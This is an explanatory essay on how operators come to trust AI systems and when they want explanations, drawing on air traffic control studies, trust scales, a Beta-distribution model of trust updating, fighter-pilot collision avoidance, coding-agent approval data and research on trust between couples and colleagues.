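# Trust and explanation in human-machine teams: when operators need an AI to explain itself, and how trust develops

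## What trust, reliance and explanation mean in a human-machine team

A human-machine team is a group of people and machines that share a task. The people may fly aircraft, treat patients or command soldiers. When the machine is an AI system, they must repeatedly decide whether to act on an output they lack the time or means to check in full. The operator is the person who makes that decision and follows, corrects or overrides the output. She can ask the system for an explanation, or she can go by what she has learned about it over time. Research on trust began with relations between people and moved on to autopilots and factory controllers. Research on explanation is almost as old as AI. MYCIN, an early system that worked from explicit rules, could show the chain of rules behind its conclusion. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) pointed out that recent gains in AI have come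 largely from techniques whose workings people find hard to follow. Many operators therefore work with systems that cannot show how they reached a conclusion, as MYCIN could.

An air traffic controller (ATCO) is handling a busy sector at peak hours when an AI system detects a conflict, meaning that two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The system suggests turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of the other. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) presented this scenario to eight licensed controllers in interviews. The controller can follow the advisory, reject it or ask why, but each option takes time that she also needs for other aircraft.

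### Trust, reliance and calibration

Her choice depends partly on whether she trusts the system. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. She is vulnerable because two aircraft will converge during her watch if the advisory is bad, and she would not need to trust the system if nothing were at stake.

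Mayer and his co-authors wrote their definition for people and limited it to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) extended the definition to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. Lee and See chose "attitude" because beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. A definition that places trust too late in this sequence confuses it with workload, self-confidence and other things that affect what people do. By this standard, Mayer's "willingness" is already close to intention. Either definition works for the controller, because both place trust before the act. Trust is her willingness to depend on the system when something is at risk. Reliance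 is her behaviour when she follows the system's output or leaves the task to it.

Trust and reliance do not always occur together. Suppose the controller trusts the system and meant to use it, but the aircraft are already close, and reading the advisory would take longer than giving the one turn she has in mind, so she gives the turn without relying on the system. Lee and See note more generally that operators sometimes lack the time to engage automation they trust, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Now suppose she distrusts the system but relies on its advisory because traffic is so heavy that she has no solution of her own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) allows for this case in AI-assisted decisions. Mayer and colleagues had already described a similar case between people, who may cooperate with someone they distrust because they lack alternatives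 or because a third party will punish any cheating.

A trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of what operators did. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, and they argue from recent evidence that trust scores do not measure this. However, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so the findings may not apply to licensed controllers.

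Whether she *should* trust the system is a separate question, which depends on its trustworthiness, the property that makes trust in it deserved. She never observes trustworthiness directly and has only her perception of it. Mayer and colleagues treat this perception as a separate element of their model, with factors that include ability and benevolence. Before she has any experience of the system, she goes by her general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person. Later she can judge the system by its track record, meaning the outcomes of its past work that she has seen or heard about.

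Predictability alone is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". His reaction is predictable, so nobody wants to bring him bad news. A conflict tool that always dealt with the higher aircraft first, however urgent the lower one, would be just as predictable, but a controller might well refuse to depend on it.

Calibrated trust matches how trustworthy the system is in the case at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Their examples come from older automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe distrust in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers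 that could have helped them.

Trust that fits a system's average performance can still be wrong in the case at hand. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and from specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or mode of the system. Suppose the conflict tool gives sound advice 95 times in 100, and nearly all its failures come when storms close part of the sector. A controller who trusts it equally in all weather has about the right level of trust on average but trusts it too much in every storm.

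The corresponding errors of behaviour are overreliance, following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance, rejecting it when it is right. If she accepted all hundred advisories, she would overrely five times. Raees and Papangelis would not call her reliance appropriate even on the other 95, because she complied without telling good advice from bad. To catch the five wrong advisories, she would have to check the system's advice. The time and effort she needs to find out whether an output is right is the verification cost. When the verification cost is low, she and the system may reach complementary performance, a joint result better than either achieves alone. If checking an advisory takes as long as solving the conflict herself, the tool saves her very little.

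### Performance trust and moral trust

So far "trust" has meant trust that the system will get the traffic right. People also trust each other to be honest and to behave decently, and the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman wanted a measure that could cover both kinds of trust, for humans and machines. They asked participants to place 62 words and phrases related to trust on a scale from trust that an agent can complete a task to trust that it will not put you at risk. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, recall that they expected two clusters but found four. In a second study, participants sorted 32 such terms, with five unrelated ones mixed in, into a bin for each of the four dimensions and a fifth bin for anything else. Between 51 and 88 percent of participants agreed on where the leading terms belonged.

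The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists all 16 items of the resulting scale. The right-hand column applies them to the controller.

| Group | Dimension | Items | For the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | Does it do as well at peak traffic as on a quiet night? |
| Performance trust | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | Can it solve a conflict among three aircraft at all? |
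| Moral trust | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | Is the reason it gives the real one? |
| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | Does it treat equally urgent flights equally? |

One system can merit more performance trust than another but less moral trust. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) imagines a weapons-targeting system that finds and hits enemy vehicles capably and reliably but takes no account of nearby civilians. A second system strikes less dependably because its designers built in restraint. Wood considers it a badly formed question to ask which is more trustworthy on a single scale.

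The evidence for two groups is firmer than for four dimensions. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle (2019) tested 798 participants in 32 conditions to see whether changes in a robot's behaviour would affect each dimension separately. The changes affected every subscale, but the overall pattern best fitted two components, reliable-capable and ethical-sincere. Malle and Ullman have since added a fifth dimension, benevolence, after 92 people sorted 41 terms into groups they chose themselves. They concede that the subscales correlate highly and that statistical analysis usually yields only two factors. People may distinguish more kinds of trust in general than they do when judging a particular machine.

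It is also unclear how much of the moral half applies to machines. Respondents can mark any item "Does Not Fit", and they do so more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. Malle and Ullman suggest that the performance items may be enough for something like a self-driving car, while a social robot that uses language may need the moral ones too. If they are right, the controller has little reason to think about sincerity when a display shows only a heading and an altitude, but more reason when the system answers "why?" in words.

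### Explanation and transparency

In the revised scale, the sincere dimension is called "transparent", meaning honest and candid. Engineers instead call a system transparent when people can see what it is doing and how it works, whether or not they understand what they see. An explanation gives a person an account of why the system produced this output rather than another.

Fennedy and colleagues use air traffic control to show that a system can have transparency without explanation, or the reverse. A vendor could disclose the entire neural network behind a conflict detector, but this wouldn't explain its alerts to controllers because the network is too complex for them to follow. Or the vendor could keep the workings secret and have the screen display "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes". This message explains the alert without transparency, but only partially, because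 it doesn't say why the system recommends moving both aircraft when the controller may think turning one would be enough. People usually want to know why one thing and not another, so a fuller explanation would address the controller's alternative.

The National Academies committee instead defined transparency as the understandability and predictability of a system, and made explainability one component of it. The other component is "display transparency", a real-time view of what the system is doing, whereas explanations give the reasons for a past action or recommendation. Under this definition, the exposed neural network would not be transparent, because nobody in the control room understands it. The committee also expected operators under time pressure to decide mainly from the real-time display, and to use explanations to understand the system better for next time.

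Using these words loosely affects how one reads the experiments. ARTIMATION, a European research project, compared three displays for resolving conflicts: the solution alone, a heat map that used colour to mark options as good or bad, and a storyboard with a timeline and an alternative. The project treated these as levels of explanation, but Fennedy and colleagues suspect they were levels of transparency, because each revealed more without guaranteeing that controllers understood more.

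The most important definition of explainability for air traffic controllers is in the second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning. EASA defines it as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application arrives at its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. An explanation is one use of that capability. EASA's definition refers to how results come about, but Fennedy and colleagues reserve "how" for transparency and "why" for explanation, so EASA's term covers some of both. Timing matters because even a good explanation of a conflict is useless to the controller once the aircraft have passed.

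EASA then splits explainability by audience. Operational explainability serves the people who work with the system, such as flight crew and controllers, and should fit the pace of operations. Development explainability, which also covers the period after operations, serves engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and safety investigators, who want far more detail about how the system works. A line of text on the radar screen may be enough for the controller. An engineer needs to know which kinds of traffic the model handles badly, and after an incident an investigator will want the reasons for the advisory even if the controller never asked for them.

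### Teammate or tool

An AI teammate is an AI system that shares a task with people and has some freedom in how it does its part. EASA distinguishes teammates from assistants by who decides and who acts. At Level 1, "assistance to human", the person makes the decisions with the system's support and carries out every action. At Level 2, "human-AI teaming", the system can select and carry out actions itself, while the person oversees it and can override it at any moment. EASA called human-AI teaming a "groundbreaking concept" when its paper came out in March 2024 (AIN, 2024). Level 3 gives the system full authority.

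Level 2 has two grades, cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps the person reach their own goal under a fixed division of tasks. In collaboration, the person and the system work towards a shared goal and redivide the tasks as they go, which requires communication and a shared understanding of the situation. In EASA's example of collaboration, the system manages speed during a descent while the pilot manages attitude and trim.

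The controller's advisory system looks like a Level 1 assistant by this test, as long as she makes the decision and gives the instructions herself. If it sent the new heading to the aircraft on its own while she supervised, it would move towards Level 2. Many researchers use the word "team" for systems well below that level.

The label is disputed even for more capable systems. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) described the US military's ambition to use intelligent machines as partners, but judged the systems of that time "largely tools and not true teammates". Wood proposes that people in medicine and war begin as "handlers" of opaque AI systems, like people who work with dogs, because a handler's responsibility for what happens is clear. He expects the relationship to become real collaboration eventually. EASA's Level 2 is closer to the handler model for now, since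 the person remains accountable for the operation however much the system does.

### Does explanation produce trust, or replace it?

One view is that explanation produces trust. Fennedy and colleagues describe controllers as sceptical by default, trusting an AI system only after it has performed consistently and shown its workings. Without explanations, controllers guess at its logic. EASA lists building trust as one purpose of operational explainability, and Konaev and colleagues found defence researchers trying to build trust into systems through features such as transparency and explainability. Experiments give this view some support, since explanations from automated systems have raised people's trust, even in emergencies. But the National Academies committee that reported this result added that explanations can also lead to overreliance, even when they contain no meaningful new information,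 so trust gained this way would not be calibrated.

On the other view, trust takes the place of explanation. Mayer and colleagues wrote that in self-directed work teams trust "must take the place of supervision", because managers can no longer watch everyone directly. Lee and See applied this idea to machines, arguing that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex to understand completely. Neither pair of claims is directly about explanation. Extending them to explanation is natural, because asking why is one way of checking on a colleague or a machine, but the extension needs its own evidence.

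The views differ on what should happen if the controller loses the explanations after a year with the system. If explanation produces her trust, that trust should weaken. If trust replaces explanation, she should already have stopped asking for most explanations, and she would hardly notice the loss until an advisory surprised her.

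## How an operator's trust changes from one interaction to the next

A controller using the conflict tool for the first time already trusts it to some degree, although she has no track record to go by. Each advisory whose outcome she sees can then raise or lower that trust. Most experiments miss these changes. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, object that researchers usually take a "snapshot" of trust with a questionnaire at the end of a session. Two operators can give the same final score even if one lost trust during the session and the other gained it.

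### Trust before first use

Until the controller has some experience with the tool, her trust depends mainly on her general propensity to trust and on the context and the problem. Dreslin and Baweja, in *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, call trust that depends on the context and the problem situational trust.

Reputation can partly make up for a lack of direct experience. In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) describe it as what others say about an agent's behaviour, and consider it most relevant when direct experience is lacking. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) gained its reputation publicly. According to Air University, the system briefly takes over the controls and corrects the flight path if, for example, the pilot has blacked out under high G-forces. In 2016, AOPA's *Automation saves another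 pilot* reported that the system was credited with saving four lives and that the Air Force had released cockpit footage of one rescue. The footage let pilots see the system save someone else before it had intervened on their own aircraft.

Developers can also tell operators how accurate a system is, which can increase trust even when the system is no better than chance. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), participants in a deception-detection task trusted machine predictions more when told the machine was 50 percent accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. The task had two possible answers, so guessing would also be right about half the time. The 50 percent claim had almost no effect when it was restated as a frequency, meaning the number of correct predictions out of a total.

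*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports a larger test with 1,994 people recruited online. Each participant read about forty real speed dates and predicted whether one of the two people would want to meet the other again. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their answer. Some participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right in 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of earlier cases. Each figure was the true accuracy of a real model, but all the models made the same predictions for the forty dates, so any difference between the groups came from the stated figure.

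Yin and colleagues counted how often participants' final answers matched the model's, and how often participants who first disagreed with the model switched to its answer. They call both measures trust, but these are measures of reliance because they record what participants did. They also asked participants to rate their trust from one to ten.

In *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), participants followed the model more over the first twenty dates when its stated accuracy was high. They agreed with it 81 percent of the time when the stated accuracy was 95 percent, and 75 percent of the time when it was 60 percent. The stated accuracy accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in agreement, 6 percent in switching and 5 percent in rated trust. People who read a figure of 60 or 70 percent behaved much like people who read none, which is hard to reconcile with Lai and Tan's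 result at 50 percent. The two experiments used different tasks, and neither shows why their results disagree.

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies could make an AI system's stated accuracy easier to understand, but that this didn't necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or the team's performance.

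### When experience contradicts the stated figure

Halfway through the speed-dating experiment, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80 percent for everyone. They then predicted twenty more dates. The stated accuracy still affected their reliance, but it now accounted for only 0.7 percent of the variation in agreement and 1.4 percent of the variation in switching. Rated trust followed the same pattern. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference in either half.

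Yin and colleagues then varied the observed accuracy. In an experiment with 757 new participants, they stated that the model's accuracy was either 60 or 90 percent. Participants who then saw the model get everything right still followed it more if they had read the higher figure. Among those who saw it get only 55 percent right, the stated figure had no detectable effect. In a further experiment with 1,042 people, the researchers widened the gap between the stated figures to 50 and 90 percent, and the stated figure now affected how much participants followed the model even after it performed poorly. The researchers suspect that the earlier gap was too small to reveal the effect.

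The same experiment gave the clearest evidence that observed accuracy matters in its own right. Participants saw the model score 55, 80 or 100 percent in the first half, then all saw identical predictions in the second. Those who had seen better performance followed the model more, whatever accuracy they had read at the start. Buijsman puts agreement at roughly 75 percent after an observed accuracy of 55 percent, 80 to 85 percent after 80 percent, and 85 to 90 percent after a perfect score. Agreement overstates reliance because it includes every date on which the person would have given the same answer anyway, so the 75 percent figure does not by itself show heavy overreliance on a model that was right little more than half the time. Switching is the better measure of reliance, and it also rose with observed accuracy.

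In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the feedback in every group, even among participants who had read that its accuracy was 90 or 95 percent and then saw it score 80. Yin and colleagues think that participants compared the model's observed accuracy with their own rather than with the stated figure. Only 68 of the 1,994 had matched the model's accuracy in the first half, so nearly everyone learned from the feedback that the model was better at the task than they were. The exception was a model with a stated accuracy of 90 percent that scored only 55. Even participants who had scored lower than that did not start to follow it more.

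A licensed controller would rarely be in these participants' position. The participants were laypeople guessing about strangers' dates, while a controller is an expert with lives at stake. They also received feedback as one summary after twenty cases, whereas a controller often sees outcomes one at a time.

### A model of trust that updates after each outcome

Attempts to describe such updating mathematically go back at least to Lee and Moray in 1992. As Guo and Yang recount, Lee and Moray calculated an operator's trust at each moment from her trust at the previous moment, task performance and any automation failure. Their equation was linear, so a failure had the same effect on a new operator's trust as on an experienced operator's.

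Guo and Yang wanted a model that would respect three findings from earlier experiments. Present trust depends heavily on trust a moment ago. Bad experiences usually change trust more than good ones. Trust also settles down as someone continues to work with the same system. They represent an operator's trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust) whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

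trust = α / (α + β)

Each success of the system adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different, usually larger, weight to β. The starting values of α and β represent the operator's trust before first use.

Suppose, for illustration, that the controller starts with α = β = 2, a good advisory adds 1 to α, and a bad one adds 3 to β.

| Stage | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
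| After 10 successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| After 1 failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| After 18 more successes | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |

After ten good advisories, one bad one undoes much of the trust the operator has gained, and she needs eighteen more good ones to return to her earlier level. This is partly because failures carry more weight than successes. But even with equal weights, a failure moves trust more than a success whenever trust is above 0.50, because trust is then closer to its maximum than to its minimum.

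The number of successes needed to make up for a failure is α/β multiplied by the ratio of the weights, here 6 × 3 = 18. An operator whose trust is 0.95 has α/β = 19 and would need 57 successes. Very high trust therefore takes longest to recover fully, although after a long record the drop may be too small to notice.

If a system's reliability is constant, an operator's trust in it eventually levels off. If the tool is right 95 percent of the time, the controller's trust approaches 0.95 / (0.95 + 3 × 0.05), or about 0.86. If it is right 70 percent of the time, her trust approaches 0.44. An operator who weighs failures more heavily than successes therefore ends up with trust below the system's actual reliability. This would be poor calibration if her trust rating were an estimate of the success rate, but it need not be one. Not every experiment finds a lasting gap. Dreslin and Baweja describe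 a study by Yu and colleagues in which thirty people inspected drinking glasses with the help of an automatic quality monitor. Their trust began below the monitor's accuracy and gradually approached it.

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones with a joystick and checked camera images for threats, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. The drones' threat detector was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. After each of 100 trials, participants reported how much they trusted the detector. The model fitted most participants well. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for the more recent Optimo model. For most participants, the estimated weight on failures was larger than the weight on successes.

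The comparison somewhat favored the new model. Guo and Yang removed from the rival models variables that their own doesn't use, such as how often the operator intervened. To predict a participant's trust, their model also used her own ratings from the first ten trials and one further rating every ten trials. With a rating only every 25 trials, the error grew to 0.085. All of these figures concern trust, and they don't show whether participants checked the images less as their ratings rose.

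### What a failure does, and when

Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even one who made larger errors. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In the speed-dating experiment, by contrast, people relied on the model more after learning that it had been wrong one time in five. This may be because they also saw their own scores and could tell that the model made fewer mistakes than they did. The controller has no such comparison when she sees a single bad advisory on her screen, so she may judge it against perfection.

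The kind of error also affects trust. Dreslin and Baweja cite research in which false alarms reduced overall trust in a machine more than misses did. For the conflict tool, a false alarm would be a warning about two aircraft that were never going to meet, and a miss would be a failure to warn about two aircraft that were going to meet. A miss could be far more dangerous, but the controller sees every false alarm, while she may not notice a miss if she had already resolved the conflict. A model that gives all failures the same weight cannot represent this difference.

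Guo and Yang list the timing of an error among the known influences on trust. In their model, a failure lowers trust more at the time if it comes early. A bad first advisory lowers the controller's trust from 0.50 to 0.29, while a failure after a long record (α = 120 and β = 20) lowers it only from 0.86 to 0.84. But the order of events has no lasting effect. After one failure and ten successes, her trust is 0.71 whether the failure came first or last.

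People may continue to distrust a model after a bad start. In the last of the speed-dating experiments, participants who had seen the model do badly in the first half followed it less throughout the second, although its predictions were now as good as those shown to other participants. They received no information about its improvement, so they had little reason to change their minds. To test the effect of timing, a study would need to give two groups the same outcomes in opposite orders and compare the groups at the end. Based on their results, Yin and colleagues warn that operators may wrongly distrust an accurate model because its first few predictions happened to be wrong, and they recommend that designers make clear how little a few cases can show.

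### Repairing trust after a failure

A colleague who has made a mistake can apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. In the Beta model, only further successes restore trust, so words could help only by changing how heavily the operator counts the failure. Suppose the tool explains that it gave the bad advisory because its weather data were out of date, and the controller accepts this as a partial excuse, so she gives the failure a weight of 1 instead of 3. Her trust then falls from 0.86 to 0.80 instead of 0.71, and returns to 0.86 after six good advisories instead of eighteen. This is desirable if the explanation is true and the fault is unlikely to recur. If neither holds, the explanation has only made her trust less calibrated.

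An apology or a promise from the conflict tool helps the controller less. Dreslin and Baweja argue that people forgive human teammates more readily than machines, especially when those teammates show a real intention to improve, and that people don't see machines as having such intentions. A promise from the tool would mean something only if its developers had changed it, and the controller would still have to wait for the next few storms to find out.

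Dreslin and Baweja also analysed comments from a trial that compared ways to recover trust after a language model's errors: confidence scores, transparency, and letting users rate and correct the answers. They report only on the last group, sixteen employees of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, eight of whom wrote comments. Everyone spotted the answer the researchers had deliberately made wrong. One participant wrote that after so many wrong or "creepy" answers they could no longer trust the model. The comments show why people lost trust, but not whether rating and correcting the answers restored any.

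Asking users to correct a system may reduce their trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants who corrected an image detector's mistakes reported less trust in it than participants who only watched, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Those who saw the accuracy rise were more convinced that the system was updating correctly than those who saw no change, but their trust was not detectably higher. Perhaps correcting an error makes users more likely to remember it.

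This seems to conflict with another finding by Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by Yin and colleagues, that people are more willing to rely on an algorithm if they can adjust its predictions slightly. The two findings may be compatible, since one concerns trust and the other reliance. A person who can overrule a system risks less by using it, even if she thinks no better of it. *This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), a field test by a US Marine, reports a somewhat similar result. Its 40 participants played a game before working with a real ground robot. Some used the game to learn what the robot could do, and others used it to train the robot's behaviour. Those who trained it spent significantly more time on the game but showed no significant difference on the indicators of trust. However, their choices between autonomous and manual control hinted at a preference for a robot they had trained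 themselves.

### Fighter pilots and the system that pulls up

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or so, but research on Auto-GCAS followed the system into service. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) found that test pilots' trust depended, among other things, on the absence of "nuisance" activations, in which the system takes control needlessly. The pilots also wanted it to pull up the way they would have, and training had to let them see and verify its reliability.

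Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) then interviewed operational F-16 pilots and reported on the first year in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, a large survey ran alongside the field study, and the researchers hoped to find out what undermines calibration. Interviews and surveys measure trust, but measuring reliance would require knowing whether pilots leave the system on, or whether they fly closer to the ground because it is there.

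Auto-GCAS also doesn't fit the Beta model well. Most pilots never need rescuing, so they mainly learn from their own flights that the system didn't interfere. It is unclear whether an uneventful flight should count as a success. A nuisance activation, however, is obvious. This may be why the test pilots cared so much about avoiding them, and why news of another pilot's rescue can matter more than a pilot's own record with the system.

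Lyons later worked on an experiment in which fighter pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, the unreliable drone added to the pilots' mental workload, but the researchers found no sign that it worsened the pilots' opinion of the other drones. Such trust has what Lee and See call specificity, because the operator trusts each part of the system according to how that part performs. Lyons cautioned that this was one study and needed replication.

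### Coding agents and the approval button

Software developers leave much larger records of their reliance on AI than a pilot study could collect. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, writes and runs code on a user's behalf. By default, it asked its first users to approve each action, but they could also let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how these choices change with experience. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent.

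These figures measure reliance. Anthropic reads the gradual rise as trust building steadily, but acknowledges that some of it may come from users configuring the product to suit their preference for independence. The rise may also partly reflect who keeps using the agent. Developers who lose trust after a week and quit are missing from the group that reaches 750 sessions. Those who remain liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to let it run from the start.

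Anthropic reports that the very longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 in early January 2026. The Decoder attributes this to a combination of growing trust, more ambitious tasks and steady improvement of the product. Guo and Yang's model would not cover such a case because it assumes that the system's ability stays the same.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. This more likely reflects a change in how they supervised the agent than a loss of trust. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but those who let the agent run must watch it and step in, so interruptions can increase along with autonomy. Neither the level of autonomy nor the interruption rate alone would show whether users relied on the agent appropriately.

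Later data show that reliance depends strongly on what the agent is asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests for permission to perform single actions but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. Most single actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate may be sensible. However, Anthropic suspects that many users click through without reading, in which case the rate measures habit more than trust. The company had a reason to stress this, since it was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. That check became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026, so a session without manual approvals no longer shows that the user chose to do without them.

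### Where the models break down

The Beta model assumes that the operator learns immediately after each task whether the system succeeded. Guo and Yang acknowledge this limitation, which one of their own examples illustrates. A home robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment that the doctor has rescheduled, and the person discovers the error only on arriving at the doctor's office. Had the robot failed to mention an optional check-up, the person might never have found out.

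Distrust can also persist when an operator doesn't see outcomes. If the controller whose trust fell to 0.29 after a bad first advisory now ignores the tool and resolves conflicts her own way, she never learns whether its advice would have worked. Her trust stays where it is, even if every later advisory would have been sound. The opposite error occurs when a developer accepts code with a hidden fault. Until the fault surfaces, the developer counts the work as a success and trusts the agent a little more. Colleagues may tell an operator about some of the outcomes the operator didn't see. *TIP* (2023), a later model from the same research group, covers how trust spreads through teams of several people and robots.

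The model also counts every success equally. Resolving ten routine conflicts between two aircraft adds as much to the controller's trust as resolving ten complex ones among four, although the routine cases are much weaker evidence of how the tool will handle the next hard one. If the tool fails mainly in storms, a calm summer could leave her with high trust and no evidence of how it performs in bad weather. She could mentally track its record in storms separately, but she would have few cases to go on, so her estimate would take a long time to stabilize. After a software update, she would also have to judge how much of the old record still applies.

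People differ in how their trust changes, as well as in how much they trust at the start. Guo and Yang sorted their participants by behavior and found three types. The "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust to the drones' performance until it stabilized, much as the model predicts. The "oscillators" had trust that rose and fell throughout. The "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout, and four participants almost never reported anything else. Guo and Yang suggest that these differences may reflect a person's propensity to trust autonomous systems. If so, a better detector might do little to raise a disbeliever's trust, at least within the hundred trials these participants completed.

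## Trust among colleagues and family, and how far the comparison holds for machines

The controller relies on other people all day without asking them to justify themselves. When the colleague in the next sector hands over an aircraft at an unusual altitude, she usually accepts it and moves on. At home, she leaves her children with her mother and doesn't ask for an account of the afternoon. She can't see into her colleague's mind or her mother's, and this doesn't trouble her. Perhaps operators could come to treat machines in much the same way. Put as premises, the argument is:

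1. People rely on close colleagues and relatives without asking for reasons, although they cannot see into those people's minds.
2. Experience of the other person justifies this reliance.
3. People can gain the same kind of experience of an AI system.

It would follow that explanations should matter less as an operator gets to know a system.

### How couples and co-workers come to trust each other

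Research on couples gives the first premise some support. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in close relationships*, surveyed established couples and distinguished three components of trust. A copy of their questionnaire at York University defines each one. Predictability means the partner's specific behaviour has been consistent. Dependability means the partner's character gives grounds for confidence when there is a risk of getting hurt. Faith is the feeling that the partner will go on caring in an uncertain future. In their model, couples move from predictability towards faith as the relationship develops, so their trust depends less on particular things the partner has done.

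One item on the dependability scale measures whether respondents believe their partner's excuses even when the excuses sound unlikely. The partner is still giving an explanation, but trust makes the listener less inclined to examine it. If the partner is lying, this is worse than having no explanation.

In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel now calls the 1985 study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary. He also describes a later study that complicates the idea that people ask fewer questions as they become more trusting. Thirty-five couples discussed a difficult issue in their relationship, and the researchers compared what the partners said aloud about each other's behaviour with their private ratings. Partners with high trust were positive in both. Those with medium trust were the most critical aloud, more so than their private view of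 each other's motives would suggest. Rempel thinks they may have been seeking reassurance. Partners with low trust sounded mild but privately thought the worst, apparently because they saw no point in a confrontation.

Criticising a partner is different from asking for reasons, and nobody has shown that operators behave like these couples. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that operators who ask no questions trust the machine. A controller who never asks the conflict tool to explain an advisory may instead have stopped expecting the tool to be useful.

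Trust between colleagues usually stops well short of faith. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) reviews several theories of how trust grows, including one that Lewicki proposed with Bunker in the 1990s. In that theory, two people start with calculus-based trust, in which each weighs the benefits of keeping the relationship against those of cheating or leaving. If they deal with each other often and in varied circumstances, they may reach knowledge-based trust, in which each knows the other well enough to predict their behavior. A few go on to identification-based trust, in which they share each other's aims so fully that one can act on the other's behalf.

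In many relationships, trust never gets beyond calculation, often because nobody needs it to. Customers want a dry cleaner to clean their clothes at a fair price and have no reason to learn how he thinks. Clients trust stockbrokers partly because the law limits what they can do. Trust in the conflict tool might reasonably stay at this level too, if the controller uses it only for simple conflicts and can check its advice quickly.

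The evidence for the stages is mixed. An early questionnaire distinguished the three types of trust, although the results for knowledge-based trust were inconsistent. A later set of three studies supported the knowledge-based and identification-based types, but the researchers dropped the calculus-based type because its questions did not form a consistent measure across different relationships. One of those studies followed people over time and confirmed that trust develops. People do seem to trust old colleagues differently from new ones, but it is much less certain that they all begin by calculating.

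Mature trust can also exist alongside routine checking. Lewicki and colleagues cite fieldwork on Italian political journalists, who cultivated politicians as sources and depended on them for information, but verified it before publishing. Lewicki and colleagues describe this as high trust together with high distrust, because the journalists were confident in some sides of the relationship and wary of others. A controller could take the same attitude to a tool she uses every day.

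Colleagues also ask for reasons when something surprises them. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an undated essay for Warwick Business School, point out that people can't see into each other's minds, so they ask for reasons, test responses and request clarification. An air traffic controller will ask a neighbouring controller why he climbed an aircraft that everyone else would have turned. She accepts a hundred ordinary handovers without asking, partly because she knows she can ask about the next odd one. The first premise therefore describes routine cases well, but it leaves out people's ability to ask when they need to.

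### Trust among strangers

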